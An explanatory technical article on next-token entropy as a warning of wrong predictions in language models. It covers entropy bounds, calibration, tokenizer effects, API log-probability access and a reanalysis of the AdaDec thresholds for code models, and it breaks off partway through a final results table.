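# Next-token entropy as a sign that a language model's top prediction is wrong

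## What next-token entropy is, and what a wrong top prediction means

A large language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate rule picks one. Next-token entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability is shared among more tokens. The model already computes these probabilities, so calculating the entropy takes little extra computation, and researchers have tried using high entropy as a sign that the most probable token may be wrong.

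How well next-token entropy warns of a wrong top prediction depends heavily on what "wrong" means, and researchers use the word in three senses. Most of the direct measurements come from open models with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside the network), which are much smaller than the strongest current models.

### From scores to a chosen token

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or fragments of code. Most English tokens are whole words, but a word can also be split into several tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), counts 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A long variable name in a program can also take several tokens, each written in a separate step with its own entropy.

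Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a real-valued score, the logit. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

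Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token, called the top-1 token, which here is "all". Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "that" about once in twelve draws. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text and the computation starts again. Under greedy decoding, a bad token in the text is always a bad top-1 token, but sampling can pick a bad token even when the top-1 token was fine.

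### The entropy of one step

Claude Shannon's formula for entropy, applied to the distribution at one step, is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the terms are 0.97 × 0.030 = 0.030, 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.078 and 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, and the entropy is their sum, 0.154 nats. The two unlikely tokens contribute about four fifths of it. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the terms are 0.367, 0.367 and 0.347, and the entropy is 1.081 nats. This is close to the maximum for three candidates, ln 3 or 1.099 nats, which occurs when all three are equally likely.

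If the probabilities matched real frequencies, the top-1 token would be right 97% of the time in the first case and 40% of the time in the second. This is the intuition for treating high entropy as a warning sign. However, entropy tracks this percentage only loosely, because distributions with the same entropy can have quite different top probabilities.

All entropy values here are in nats. Some papers, such as *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026), use the base-2 logarithm and get bits instead; 1.081 nats is 1.56 bits.

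Entropy also depends on temperature, a constant that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the textbook example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and the entropy falls from 1.21 to 0.93 nats. The order of the tokens stays the same, so the lower entropy doesn't change whether the top-1 token is right.

Entropy is computed from the whole distribution, so it stays the same whichever token the decoder picks. Surprisal is −ln p of the chosen token. If the decoder samples the 1% token from the first distribution above, the surprisal is 4.6 nats, while the entropy is still 0.154 nats. *TRACE* (2026), a method for judging an answer from the record of its generation, logs both values at every step because surprisal can be much higher than entropy when the decoder picks an improbable token.

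### Three meanings of "wrong"

Suppose the known correct answer to a small programming exercise is this function:

```python
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
    return total
```

After the first line, a model gives probability 0.5 to `result`, 0.4 to `total` and 0.1 to `s`. The token in the known answer, `total`, is called the reference token (or ground-truth token). The model's top-1 token is `result`, so this step is a mismatch. But if the model goes on to write `result` in all three places, its function returns the same sums and passes the same tests, so the mismatch doesn't make the code wrong.

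If the top-1 token on the second line is `1` where the reference has `0`, that is also a mismatch, and this time every sum comes out one too high. A later `return total - 1` could still correct the result, but few models would write it.

Mismatch, the first meaning of "wrong", is easy to measure. *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran nine open models over the reference solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and recorded where each model ranked each reference token. This produced well over 100,000 labelled steps per model without anyone reading a program. The drawback is that a renamed variable counts as much as a wrong constant.

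In the second meaning, the wrong prediction is the token at which the output departs from a correct answer. He et al. also use this meaning, call such a token a drift point, and define it to exclude the `result` case. They take programs that fail their tests, remove names and comments, and compare the remaining syntactic structure with the reference's. A human annotator then marks the earliest real divergence, ignoring variable names and accepting valid alternative implementations. For example, writing `>` where the reference has `>=` is a drift point.

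Mathematical reasoning in prose has no syntax tree to compare, so researchers test a token by having the model continue from it many times. Lin, Liang and colleagues (*Critical Tokens Matter*, 2024) generated 64 continuations from every token of an incorrect solution. They define the critical token as the first one where none of the 64 continuations reaches the right answer and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In one example, the critical token was "owed", and the model often solved the problem when "paid" replaced it.

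*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding criterion. It defines a cliff token as one at which the estimated chance of success drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B factored 1,092 as 2 · 2 · 7 · 7 · 13, with a 7 where a 3 belonged. The solution was recoverable before that 7, but most continuations after it failed.

These definitions identify tokens that matter, but often not the ones a human would mark as the error. Lin and colleagues found that the critical token differed from the token annotators had marked in 65 of 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and in 87 of 100 on the harder MATH set. A solution can also recover after a cliff token. Of the 358 solutions in which Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended in the correct answer. In one of these, the chance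 of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither token was the miscalculated number. It then rose to 0.80 once the model had written "But wait" and begun to redo its arithmetic.

The word "impossible" is also imprecise, because it means that one model failed 64 times in a row. A token that leaves a true 4% chance of success would produce that result about 7% of the time, and a stronger model might easily recover from the same position.

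The third meaning is that the finished output is wrong, because the program fails a test or the final answer is incorrect. For code, the usual summary is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all its tests. This is the meaning users care about, but it is the least directly tied to any single prediction, since one result covers hundreds of tokens. Very few of those tokens can determine the result, as in *TRACE*'s example of a fluent answer that gets its last digit wrong.

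Departing from the most likely continuation can be as harmless in prose as it is in naming a variable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checkable problems, forced solutions to begin with improbable words, and correctness changed little. In its worked example, solutions that began with "Convert" and "Initially", the 19th and 20th most probable openings, reached the same correct answer as those that began with the two most probable ones.

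A wrong top prediction can mean that the top-1 token differs from the reference, that the output goes wrong at that step, or that the finished output fails. There is no reason to expect high entropy at a step to predict all three equally well. The step with `result`, `total` and `s` has an entropy of 0.94 nats, although the choice between them makes no important difference. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the same thing in ordinary text, where "company" and "company's" can split the probability between them. Entropy is calculated from the probabilities alone, so two names for one variable raise it as much as two incompatible algorithms would.

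### Teacher forcing

To count mismatches, a researcher needs the model's prediction at every position of the reference answer. The standard procedure is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding text at each step, regardless of what it would have written. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to Shannon's guessing game, in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the correct word after a wrong guess, and then guesses the following word with the correct text in view.

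He et al. feed in the problem and the first k tokens of the reference solution, record the entropy of the resulting distribution and the rank of the reference token, and then extend the prefix by one reference token. In the example above, the model's top-1 token is `result`, but the procedure appends `total`. Later uses of `total` are then easy to predict because the name is already in the text, so the naming difference counts as only one mismatch. If the model had run freely and someone had compared its program with the reference position by position, the same choice would have produced three mismatches. If the model had then written `total` on the last line, that token would have matched the reference but crashed the program, which never defined that name.

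Teacher forcing avoids this problem, but it gives the model a context that the model might not have generated. That context is always correct, and often a person wrote it in a style unlike the model's. In actual use, the context is the model's own output, including any earlier mistakes.

Researchers call the possible harm from this gap exposure bias, and they have disagreed about its size. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared continuations of real text with continuations of model-written text. It found only a limited loss in quality, with no sign that the loss grew during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concludes that errors do accumulate in models trained by teacher forcing, because each error changes the context for everything after it. Both results predate the models discussed here, so they are weak evidence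 about them. It is safest to assume that a teacher-forced measurement describes entropy when the preceding text is correct, and that entropy in free generation needs to be measured separately.

### How to score a warning

A warning rule sets a threshold and flags every step whose entropy lies above it. A flagged step with an acceptable top-1 token is a false alarm; a wrong top-1 token on an unflagged step is a missed error. Here are invented counts for 1,000 steps:

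| | Top-1 token wrong | Top-1 token acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 830 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all steps that are wrong, 100 of 1,000 or 10%. This is realistic for mismatches, since He and colleagues collected about 19,000 mismatches and 161,000 matches for one 6.7-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, 60 of 130 or 46%. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the rule flags, 60 of 100 or 60%.

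Accuracy is a poor measure here. The rule classifies 890 steps correctly, but a rule that never flags anything would classify 900 correctly. The chapter *Logistic Regression* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives a more extreme example. Of a million tweets, 100 are about a certain company's pies, so a detector that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, and the rule still flags 60% of wrong steps and 70 in every 900 acceptable ones. It then flags 6 wrong steps and 77 acceptable ones, so precision drops from 46% to 7%. The base rate differs among the three meanings of "wrong". Mismatches are fairly common, while a failing program of a hundred tokens may contain a single drift point.

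AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct step, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two errors have entropies of 1.3 and 0.2, and three correct steps have entropies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. The first error has a higher entropy than all three correct steps, and the second has a higher entropy than two of them, so the error is higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so when errors are rare, a rule can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms.

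Precision and recall can't be compared directly between papers that define the positive class differently. The table above treats errors as positive. He and colleagues label a step positive when the reference token is the top-1 token, so their precision and recall measure how well low entropy identifies correct predictions, which make up nine steps in ten. AUROC is the same under either labelling.

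## How much an entropy value says about the chance of error

Suppose a model's next-token distribution is exactly right, so that each token comes next in such contexts with the probability the model gives it. If the largest probability is p_max, the top-1 token is wrong with probability 1 − p_max, and no other guess has a smaller chance of error. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) states this result for guessing problems in general. Here "wrong" means that the guess differs from the token that actually comes next, because the probabilities are for the next token and don't directly give the chance that a finished program works.

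The formula contains only the largest probability, p_max, while entropy depends on all the probabilities. For a model like this, entropy can therefore indicate an error only to the extent that it limits the possible values of p_max.

### The range of error at a given entropy

The simplest limit takes two lines to prove. Entropy is the average surprisal, Σ p_i (−ln p_i). The top-1 token has the smallest surprisal of all, −ln p_max, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest member:

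H ≥ −ln p_max, and therefore 1 − p_max ≤ 1 − e^(−H)

Prasad (2014), in *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds*, gives essentially this proof and calls the result the Feder-Merhav bound. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, apply the same inequality to language models. For the earlier distribution of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, whose entropy is 0.154 nats, the bound gives a chance of error of at most 14%, while the actual chance is 3%.

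Another upper bound is half the entropy in bits, which is 0.72 times the entropy in nats. In the same example it gives 11%. It is tighter than the exponential bound when the entropy is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and looser above that. At ln 2 both bounds equal 50%. Sason and Verdú credit the half-entropy bound to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. Hu and Xing (2012) write in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* that Kovalevskij was possibly the first to derive an upper bound of this kind, in 1965. His bound consists of straight segments joining the points for one, two, three and more equally likely tokens. The first segment is the half-entropy bound, and his bound is never looser than either of the simpler ones.

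All three also hold for averages over many steps, so they are looser than they need to be for a single step. At a single step with 0.3 nats of entropy, the error chance is highest when one rival token has all the remaining probability. The split is then about 91 to 9, so the error chance is at most about 9%. But if the model is split evenly between two tokens at 43% of the steps in a program and certain at all the others, the average entropy is also 0.3 nats, and about 22% of its top-1 tokens are wrong.

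The lower bound on error comes from Fano's inequality, which dates from 1952. Sakai (2018), in *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets*, states it in natural logarithms. With ε for the error chance 1 − p_max and M for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, it reads

H ≤ h(ε) + ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the entropy of a two-way split. The right-hand side is the largest entropy possible at that error chance. A distribution reaches it when the top-1 token has 1 − ε and all the other tokens share ε equally.

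Two distributions show how far apart the bounds can be. In the first, two tokens have probability 0.5 each, and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the second, one token has probability 0.9 and 40 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, so each has 0.0025. The top token contributes 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 and the 40 others together contribute 0.1 × 5.991 = 0.599, for a total of 0.694 nats. The entropies are almost equal, but the top token is wrong 50% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

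With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, Fano's inequality allows an error chance as low as 4.3% at this entropy. To reach that minimum, a model would have to spread the 4.3% evenly over every other token in the vocabulary, which no useful model is likely to do. The case with 40 alternatives is plausible, though. A model might give a high probability to ending a sentence and still give a little to dozens of ways of continuing it.

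Solving both limits for a single step and a vocabulary of 150,000 gives these ranges:

| Entropy (nats) | Lowest possible error chance | Highest possible error chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 9% |
| 0.693 | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 76% |
| 3.0 | 21% | 95% |

If the model is calibrated, an entropy near zero guarantees that the top-1 token is very probably correct. High entropy guarantees much less, since at 1.5 nats the top-1 token could still be correct nine times in ten. A warning rule can therefore rely more on low entropy to identify correct tokens than on high entropy to identify errors.

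### Entropy compared with simpler scores

If the error chance is 1 − p_max, the obvious question is why anyone would use entropy instead of 1 − p_max itself. There are two other candidates as well. One is the gap (or margin) between the two largest probabilities, where a small gap is the warning sign. The other is varentropy, the variance of the surprisal around its mean:

V = Σ p_i (−ln p_i − H)²

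Here are all four for a few distributions:

| Distribution | Entropy | 1 − p_max | Gap | Varentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, with 40 tokens sharing 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| 0.9, with 1,000 tokens sharing 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 7.5 |
| 0.3, with seven tokens at 0.1 each | 1.97 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Entropy ranks the step with 1,000 alternatives as riskier than the coin flip, although its chance of error is a fifth as large. The gap wrongly ranks the coin flip as the riskiest step, ahead of the last distribution, where the top-1 token is wrong 70% of the time.

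For a perfectly calibrated model, no score computed from the distribution can have a higher AUROC than 1 − p_max. To see why, take two steps with error chances a and b, where a is larger. AUROC counts only pairs in which one step is an error and the other isn't. The probability that only the riskier step is an error is a(1 − b), and the probability that only the safer step is an error is b(1 − a). The first is larger by a − b, so ranking the riskier step higher is correct more often than the reverse. The same holds for every pair of steps, so the best possible ranking is by error chance, which is 1 − p_max for a calibrated model. With the coin flip and the 1,000 alternatives, the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, but entropy ranks the safer step higher.

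In this argument, "perfectly calibrated" means that whenever the model produces a given distribution, the observed token frequencies match the whole distribution. This is stricter than the usual requirement that tokens given 80% are right 80% of the time. For example, the top-1 token might have probability 0.8 in two equally common groups of steps. In the first group, a single rival has the other 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 nats. In the second, 200 tokens share the 0.2 equally, and the entropy is 1.56 nats. If the top-1 token is wrong 10% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second, it is right 80% of the time overall, which meets the usual requirement. Entropy still distinguishes the two groups, but 1 − p_max doesn't because it is 0.2 in both.

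In practice, entropy can predict errors better than p_max only if the probabilities of the unlikely tokens carry information about errors that p_max doesn't capture. This can happen, for example, if a long tail of unlikely tokens is typical of contexts unlike the training data. Overconfidence alone doesn't give entropy an advantage. If a model's real accuracy is lower than stated but still depends only on p_max and rises with it, then 1 − p_max still gives the best order. This argument applies only to mismatches. None of the scores is guaranteed to give the best order for drift points, because a model can split its probability between two harmless variable names and put nearly all of it on a wrong operator.

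Evans and colleagues defend entropy partly by showing that the largest probability is at least e^(−H) / (1 − e^(−H)) times the second largest. At a low entropy such as 0.1 nats, the top-1 token must therefore be at least 9.5 times as probable as the next most likely token. From ln 2 upwards, the bound is 1 or less, which every distribution satisfies. But high entropy doesn't imply that the top two probabilities are close. The distribution with 40 alternatives has the same entropy as the coin flip, but its ratio is 360 and the coin flip's is 1.

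Varentropy does separate those two cases, with values of 3.1 and 0. It would be a poor warning on its own, because it is zero both when the model is certain and when the model divides its probability equally among a thousand tokens. It makes more sense alongside entropy, since high entropy with low varentropy indicates several tokens of similar probability. Evans and colleagues list one such decoder, Entropix (2024), which uses entropy together with what they describe as its variance. For a perfectly calibrated model, the pair does not predict errors better than 1 − p_max. Whether it does for other models has to be tested.

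### Calibration before and after post-training

Everything so far depends on the model's probabilities being right. There is reason to expect them to be roughly right in a base model, one trained only to predict text, because training minimises the log loss, which is the surprisal of the token that came next. This loss is proper, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies.

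Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which still uses the log loss, and then move to methods that reward preferred answers and generally don't use it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B that differ only in their post-training. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the third, which had a further round of direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and was significantly miscalibrated. Base models with under a billion parameters were already well calibrated, so size doesn't seem to matter. The comparison is good evidence about the cause because the three models share a lineage. But it measures confidence in the meaning of a whole answer, which can take many tokens to write, so it only suggests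 what happens when the model predicts a single token.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests and that instruction tuning harms calibration, even where accuracy improves. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so they favour confident guessing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the 2023 Llama 2 models and found the base version well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

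The chat format may be part of the problem. Assistants tend to begin with words such as "Certainly", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first token's probabilities matched accuracy poorly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This related finding is more worrying for a warning based on next-token entropy, because in ordinary generation everything the model has written so far appears as its own output.

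*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives the most direct evidence on entropy itself. It compares the average entropy of text a model generates with the model's average log loss on real text. If the model's distributions are right, the two are equal, because the expected surprisal of the next token is the entropy. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the log loss, which means the tuned models were more certain but worse at predicting human text. The changes of temperature also lowered the entropy and raised the log loss.

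This result covers a much larger model than most measurements in this field do, but it needs careful interpretation. Part of the higher loss may come from the assistant's learned writing style rather than from mistakes. The two averages could also agree if the model were overconfident at half of the steps and underconfident at the rest.

The same paper found that entropy per step rises as a model generates more text, while the log loss on real text stays flat or falls slightly. On two of the datasets (encyclopedia text and stories), entropy rose about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. A fixed threshold would therefore flag more steps late in a long output than early, and a threshold chosen on teacher-forced text could be far from the right value for free generation.

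When a model is overconfident, the upper bounds on error no longer hold. Suppose two tokens follow a context 60% and 40% of the time, but training has sharpened the model's probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.37 nats, which lowers the exponential bound on the chance of error to 31%, but the top-1 token is still wrong 40% of the time. Hu and Xing similarly point out that a classifier's error can exceed Kovalevskij's bound when the classifier lacks the exact probabilities. A user can't detect overconfidence from the distribution alone and has to measure it by checking predictions against known answers.

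### Temperature, tokenizers and missing tokens

Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfidence, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) says it is often more effective than methods applied during training. The method is to choose one temperature using examples with known answers and apply it to all later steps. This leaves the top-1 tokens unchanged but can change how the steps rank by entropy. At temperature 1, the coin flip and the distribution with 40 alternatives both have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The coin flip's entropy is the same at any temperature, but the other distribution's falls to 0.004 nats at temperature 0.5 and rises to 3.13 nats at temperature 2, where its top-1 token has a probability of only 0.32. So the temperature affects AUROC as well as the threshold, and an entropy value means little without the temperature used to compute it.

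The maximum entropy rises with vocabulary size, from 10.4 nats with 32,000 tokens to 11.9 with 150,000. Over the same range, Fano's lower bound on the chance of error at 0.69 nats falls only from 4.8% to 4.3%, so vocabulary size makes little difference at the entropy values that matter most. Sakai notes that the right-hand side of Fano's inequality grows without limit as the number of possible outcomes increases, provided the chance of error is above zero. Some researchers, including Evans and colleagues, divide the entropy by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1. On that scale, an even split between two tokens scores only 0.06 with a vocabulary of 150,000, which makes serious doubt look negligible.

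How the tokenizer divides words matters more. Suppose a model gives the names `total_count`, `total_sum` and `result` probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If each name is one token, the entropy at that step is 1.08 nats and the top-1 token is wrong 60% of the time. If the first two names begin with a shared token `total_`, the model first chooses between `total_` and `result`, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56 nats. If it picks `total_`, it then chooses between the two endings, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The expected total is the same, 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.69 = 1.08, but a threshold of 0.8 nats would flag the single step and neither of the two smaller ones. A threshold chosen for one model family therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

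Many interfaces return log-probabilities (ln p, often called logprobs) for only a few of the most probable tokens. A user may rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and compute the entropy from them. In the earlier distribution with 40 alternatives, the top five tokens have a total probability of 0.91, and rescaling gives 0.989 for the first and 0.0027 for each of the others. The entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.08 nats, or to 0.35 nats if the top 20 tokens are used, while the entropy of the coin flip stays at 0.69 nats in both cases.

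Evans and colleagues point out that leaving out the tail biases the entropy downwards. In this example the bias happens to help, since the truncated entropy separates the safe step from the risky one and the full entropy doesn't, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Truncated entropy is a different score with its own threshold, and researchers should report it as a separate score.

A user who doesn't rescale the listed probabilities can instead bound the full entropy. The five listed tokens contribute 0.155 nats, and the missing probability is 0.09. No missing token can be more probable than the last one listed, so each has a surprisal of at least 5.99 nats, and together they add at least 0.54 nats. They add at most 1.29 nats, which happens if the missing probability is spread evenly over the rest of a 150,000-token vocabulary. The full entropy therefore lies between 0.69 and 1.44 nats.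 By contrast, the score 1 − p_max can be computed exactly from a single returned value.

If an interface returns no probabilities, a user may still be able to sample the next token many times from the same context. Evans and colleagues cite results showing that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for a good entropy estimate grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. Estimating p_max takes far fewer samples. The share of the most frequent token among 100 samples is typically within about five percentage points of that token's true probability, whatever the vocabulary size.

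### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

Many commercial models, including some of the strongest, don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate entropy. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its entry for 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. Developers using GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna can get the probabilities only by turning reasoning off. Enforcing an output format may also make log-probabilities unavailable. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user's report on OpenAI's forum, describes those two older models returning empty lists of log-probabilities whenever a JSON schema was in force.

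In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users later began to get error messages for Gemini 3 models, according to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* In another thread on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the earlier thread had reported losing them on 2.5 too.

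Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists both log-probability settings as ignored, so a program that requests the values doesn't receive them. Most unsupported settings produce no error message.

Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities usually do so for only a short list of tokens. Evans and colleagues give OpenAI's limit as 20. Researchers need a model they can run themselves to compute the full entropy at every step, which is one reason most direct measurements come from open models.

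## Predicting mismatches with reference code, and setting a threshold

A given entropy is mathematically consistent with a wide range of error chances, so researchers have to measure how often high-entropy steps are mismatches. He and colleagues measured this for Python code in teacher-forced runs, with between 129,000 and 181,000 steps per model. Their nine models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are two DeepSeek-Coder models, StableCode-Instruct-3B, two Qwen2.5 models and four Qwen3 models. They also learned an entropy threshold for each model, and their decoder, AdaDec, pauses to compare alternatives when entropy exceeds it.

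### Entropy and the rank of the reference token

At each step, He and colleagues compared the entropy with the rank of the reference token, which is 1 if it is the model's top-1 token, 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. They used the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities put the same steps in the same order. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.52 across the models.

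These values look moderate, but more than 80% of the steps tie at rank 1, and ties limit how high the correlation can go. Suppose the rank did nothing except separate matches from mismatches. If the n steps stand in order of entropy, the mismatches are on average n(AUROC − ½) places above the matches. The places themselves have a standard deviation of n/√12. With m for the share of mismatches, the correlation is then

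ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3m(1 − m))

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B has an AUROC of 0.93 and mismatches at 10.6% of steps, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.46, matching the measured value. Even a perfect AUROC would give only 0.53 at that mismatch rate. For the DeepSeek-Coder, StableCode and Qwen3 models, the formula and the measurement agree to within 0.01, so the correlations add almost nothing to the AUROC values. The formula also shows that Qwen3-0.6B has the highest correlation of the nine models, despite having the lowest AUROC, because it has more mismatches.

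It is unclear which programs these steps come from. He and colleagues say the correlation study covers the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, and report 180,879 steps for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They say they learned the thresholds on another benchmark, BigCodeBench, where the same model produced 161,856 matches and 19,023 mismatches, which also add up to 180,879. HumanEval's solutions would have to average about 1,100 tokens to produce that many steps, and most are only a few lines long. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, so its solutions would average a plausible 159 tokens. The correlations therefore probably describe BigCodeBench too, and shouldn't be counted as a second test on different programs.

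### From labelled steps to a threshold

To learn a threshold, He and colleagues first run each model over the BigCodeBench solutions, which are Python programs that use real libraries. They label a step 1 if the top-1 token matches the reference token and 0 if it doesn't. This produces roughly 100,000 to 160,000 matches and 16,000 to 23,000 mismatches per model. They then discard matches at random until the two classes are the same size, because one bad token can ruin a program and the classifier should therefore be good at detecting mismatches.

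On the balanced data they fit a logistic regression, a curve that turns a number into a probability. The only input is the entropy H:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁H)))

The coefficient β₁ is negative because matches become less likely as entropy rises. Next, they try every cutoff probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set and keep the most accurate one, p*. The last step is to solve for the entropy at which the curve passes through p*:

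τ = (ln(p* / (1 − p*)) − β₀) / β₁

Suppose the coefficients are β₀ = 1.2 and β₁ = −3 (invented values) and the best cutoff is 0.10. Then ln(0.1/0.9) is −2.197, and the threshold is (−2.197 − 1.2) / (−3) = 1.13 nats, which happens to be the value He and colleagues learned for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

P(match) always falls as entropy rises, so trying different cutoffs for the probability is the same as trying different cutoffs for the entropy, and the threshold could be set without the regression. Balancing the classes changes β₀, and therefore p*, but it barely affects the entropy cutoff, which is chosen to maximize accuracy on the validation set.

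The learned thresholds range from 0.62 nats for Qwen3-1.7B to 1.32 for Qwen3-0.6B, and the AUROC ranges from 0.89 to 0.93. Some of the spread in thresholds may be noise, because accuracy hardly changes when the threshold moves slightly from its most accurate value. About half of the steps with entropy near that value are mismatches, so a small move gains about as many correct labels as it loses.

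An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which is below the threshold for every model except Qwen3-1.7B. The rule would therefore treat an even split as safe for the other eight models.

When entropy is above the threshold, the reference token is usually still near the top of the model's ranking. Excluding ranks beyond 20, He and colleagues found that its average rank was 2.6 to 3.4 on steps above the threshold, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 on the others. This is why their decoder considers only three candidates.

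### What the classifier scores amount to

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B has the best scores of the nine models. He and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.05%, a precision of 92.76%, a recall of 97.61% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.951. Precision, recall and F1 treat matches as the positive class, and matches make up 89.4% of the steps. A rule that always answers "match" would have an accuracy of 89.4% and an F1 score of 0.944. The learned threshold improves accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and F1 by 0.007 over that rule.

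The published scores make it possible to work out how the threshold performs as a warning. What follows is a calculation from the paper's table, and He and colleagues don't report these figures themselves. Let π be the share of matches, r the recall and q the precision. False alarms are π(1 − r) of all steps, and missed mismatches are πr(1 − q)/q. Together they must equal the error rate of 8.95%, which gives π = 0.894. This agrees with the raw counts, which give 0.895, so the scores come from data with the natural mix of classes and not from the balanced set. For every 1,000 steps, the result is:

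| | Mismatch | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 21 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 68 | 873 | 941 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The threshold flags about 6% of steps and catches only a little over 35% of all mismatches. A flag raises the chance of a mismatch from 11% to about 64%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 7%. Some of the 38 flagged mismatches will be harmless differences, such as another name for a variable, so the share of flags that point to a real error must be lower than 64%.

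The same calculation gives similar results for the other models. The last four columns are derived from the published scores:

| Model | Threshold (nats) | AUROC | Mismatches, % of steps | Flagged, % of steps | Mismatches among flagged steps | Mismatches caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 61% | 42% |
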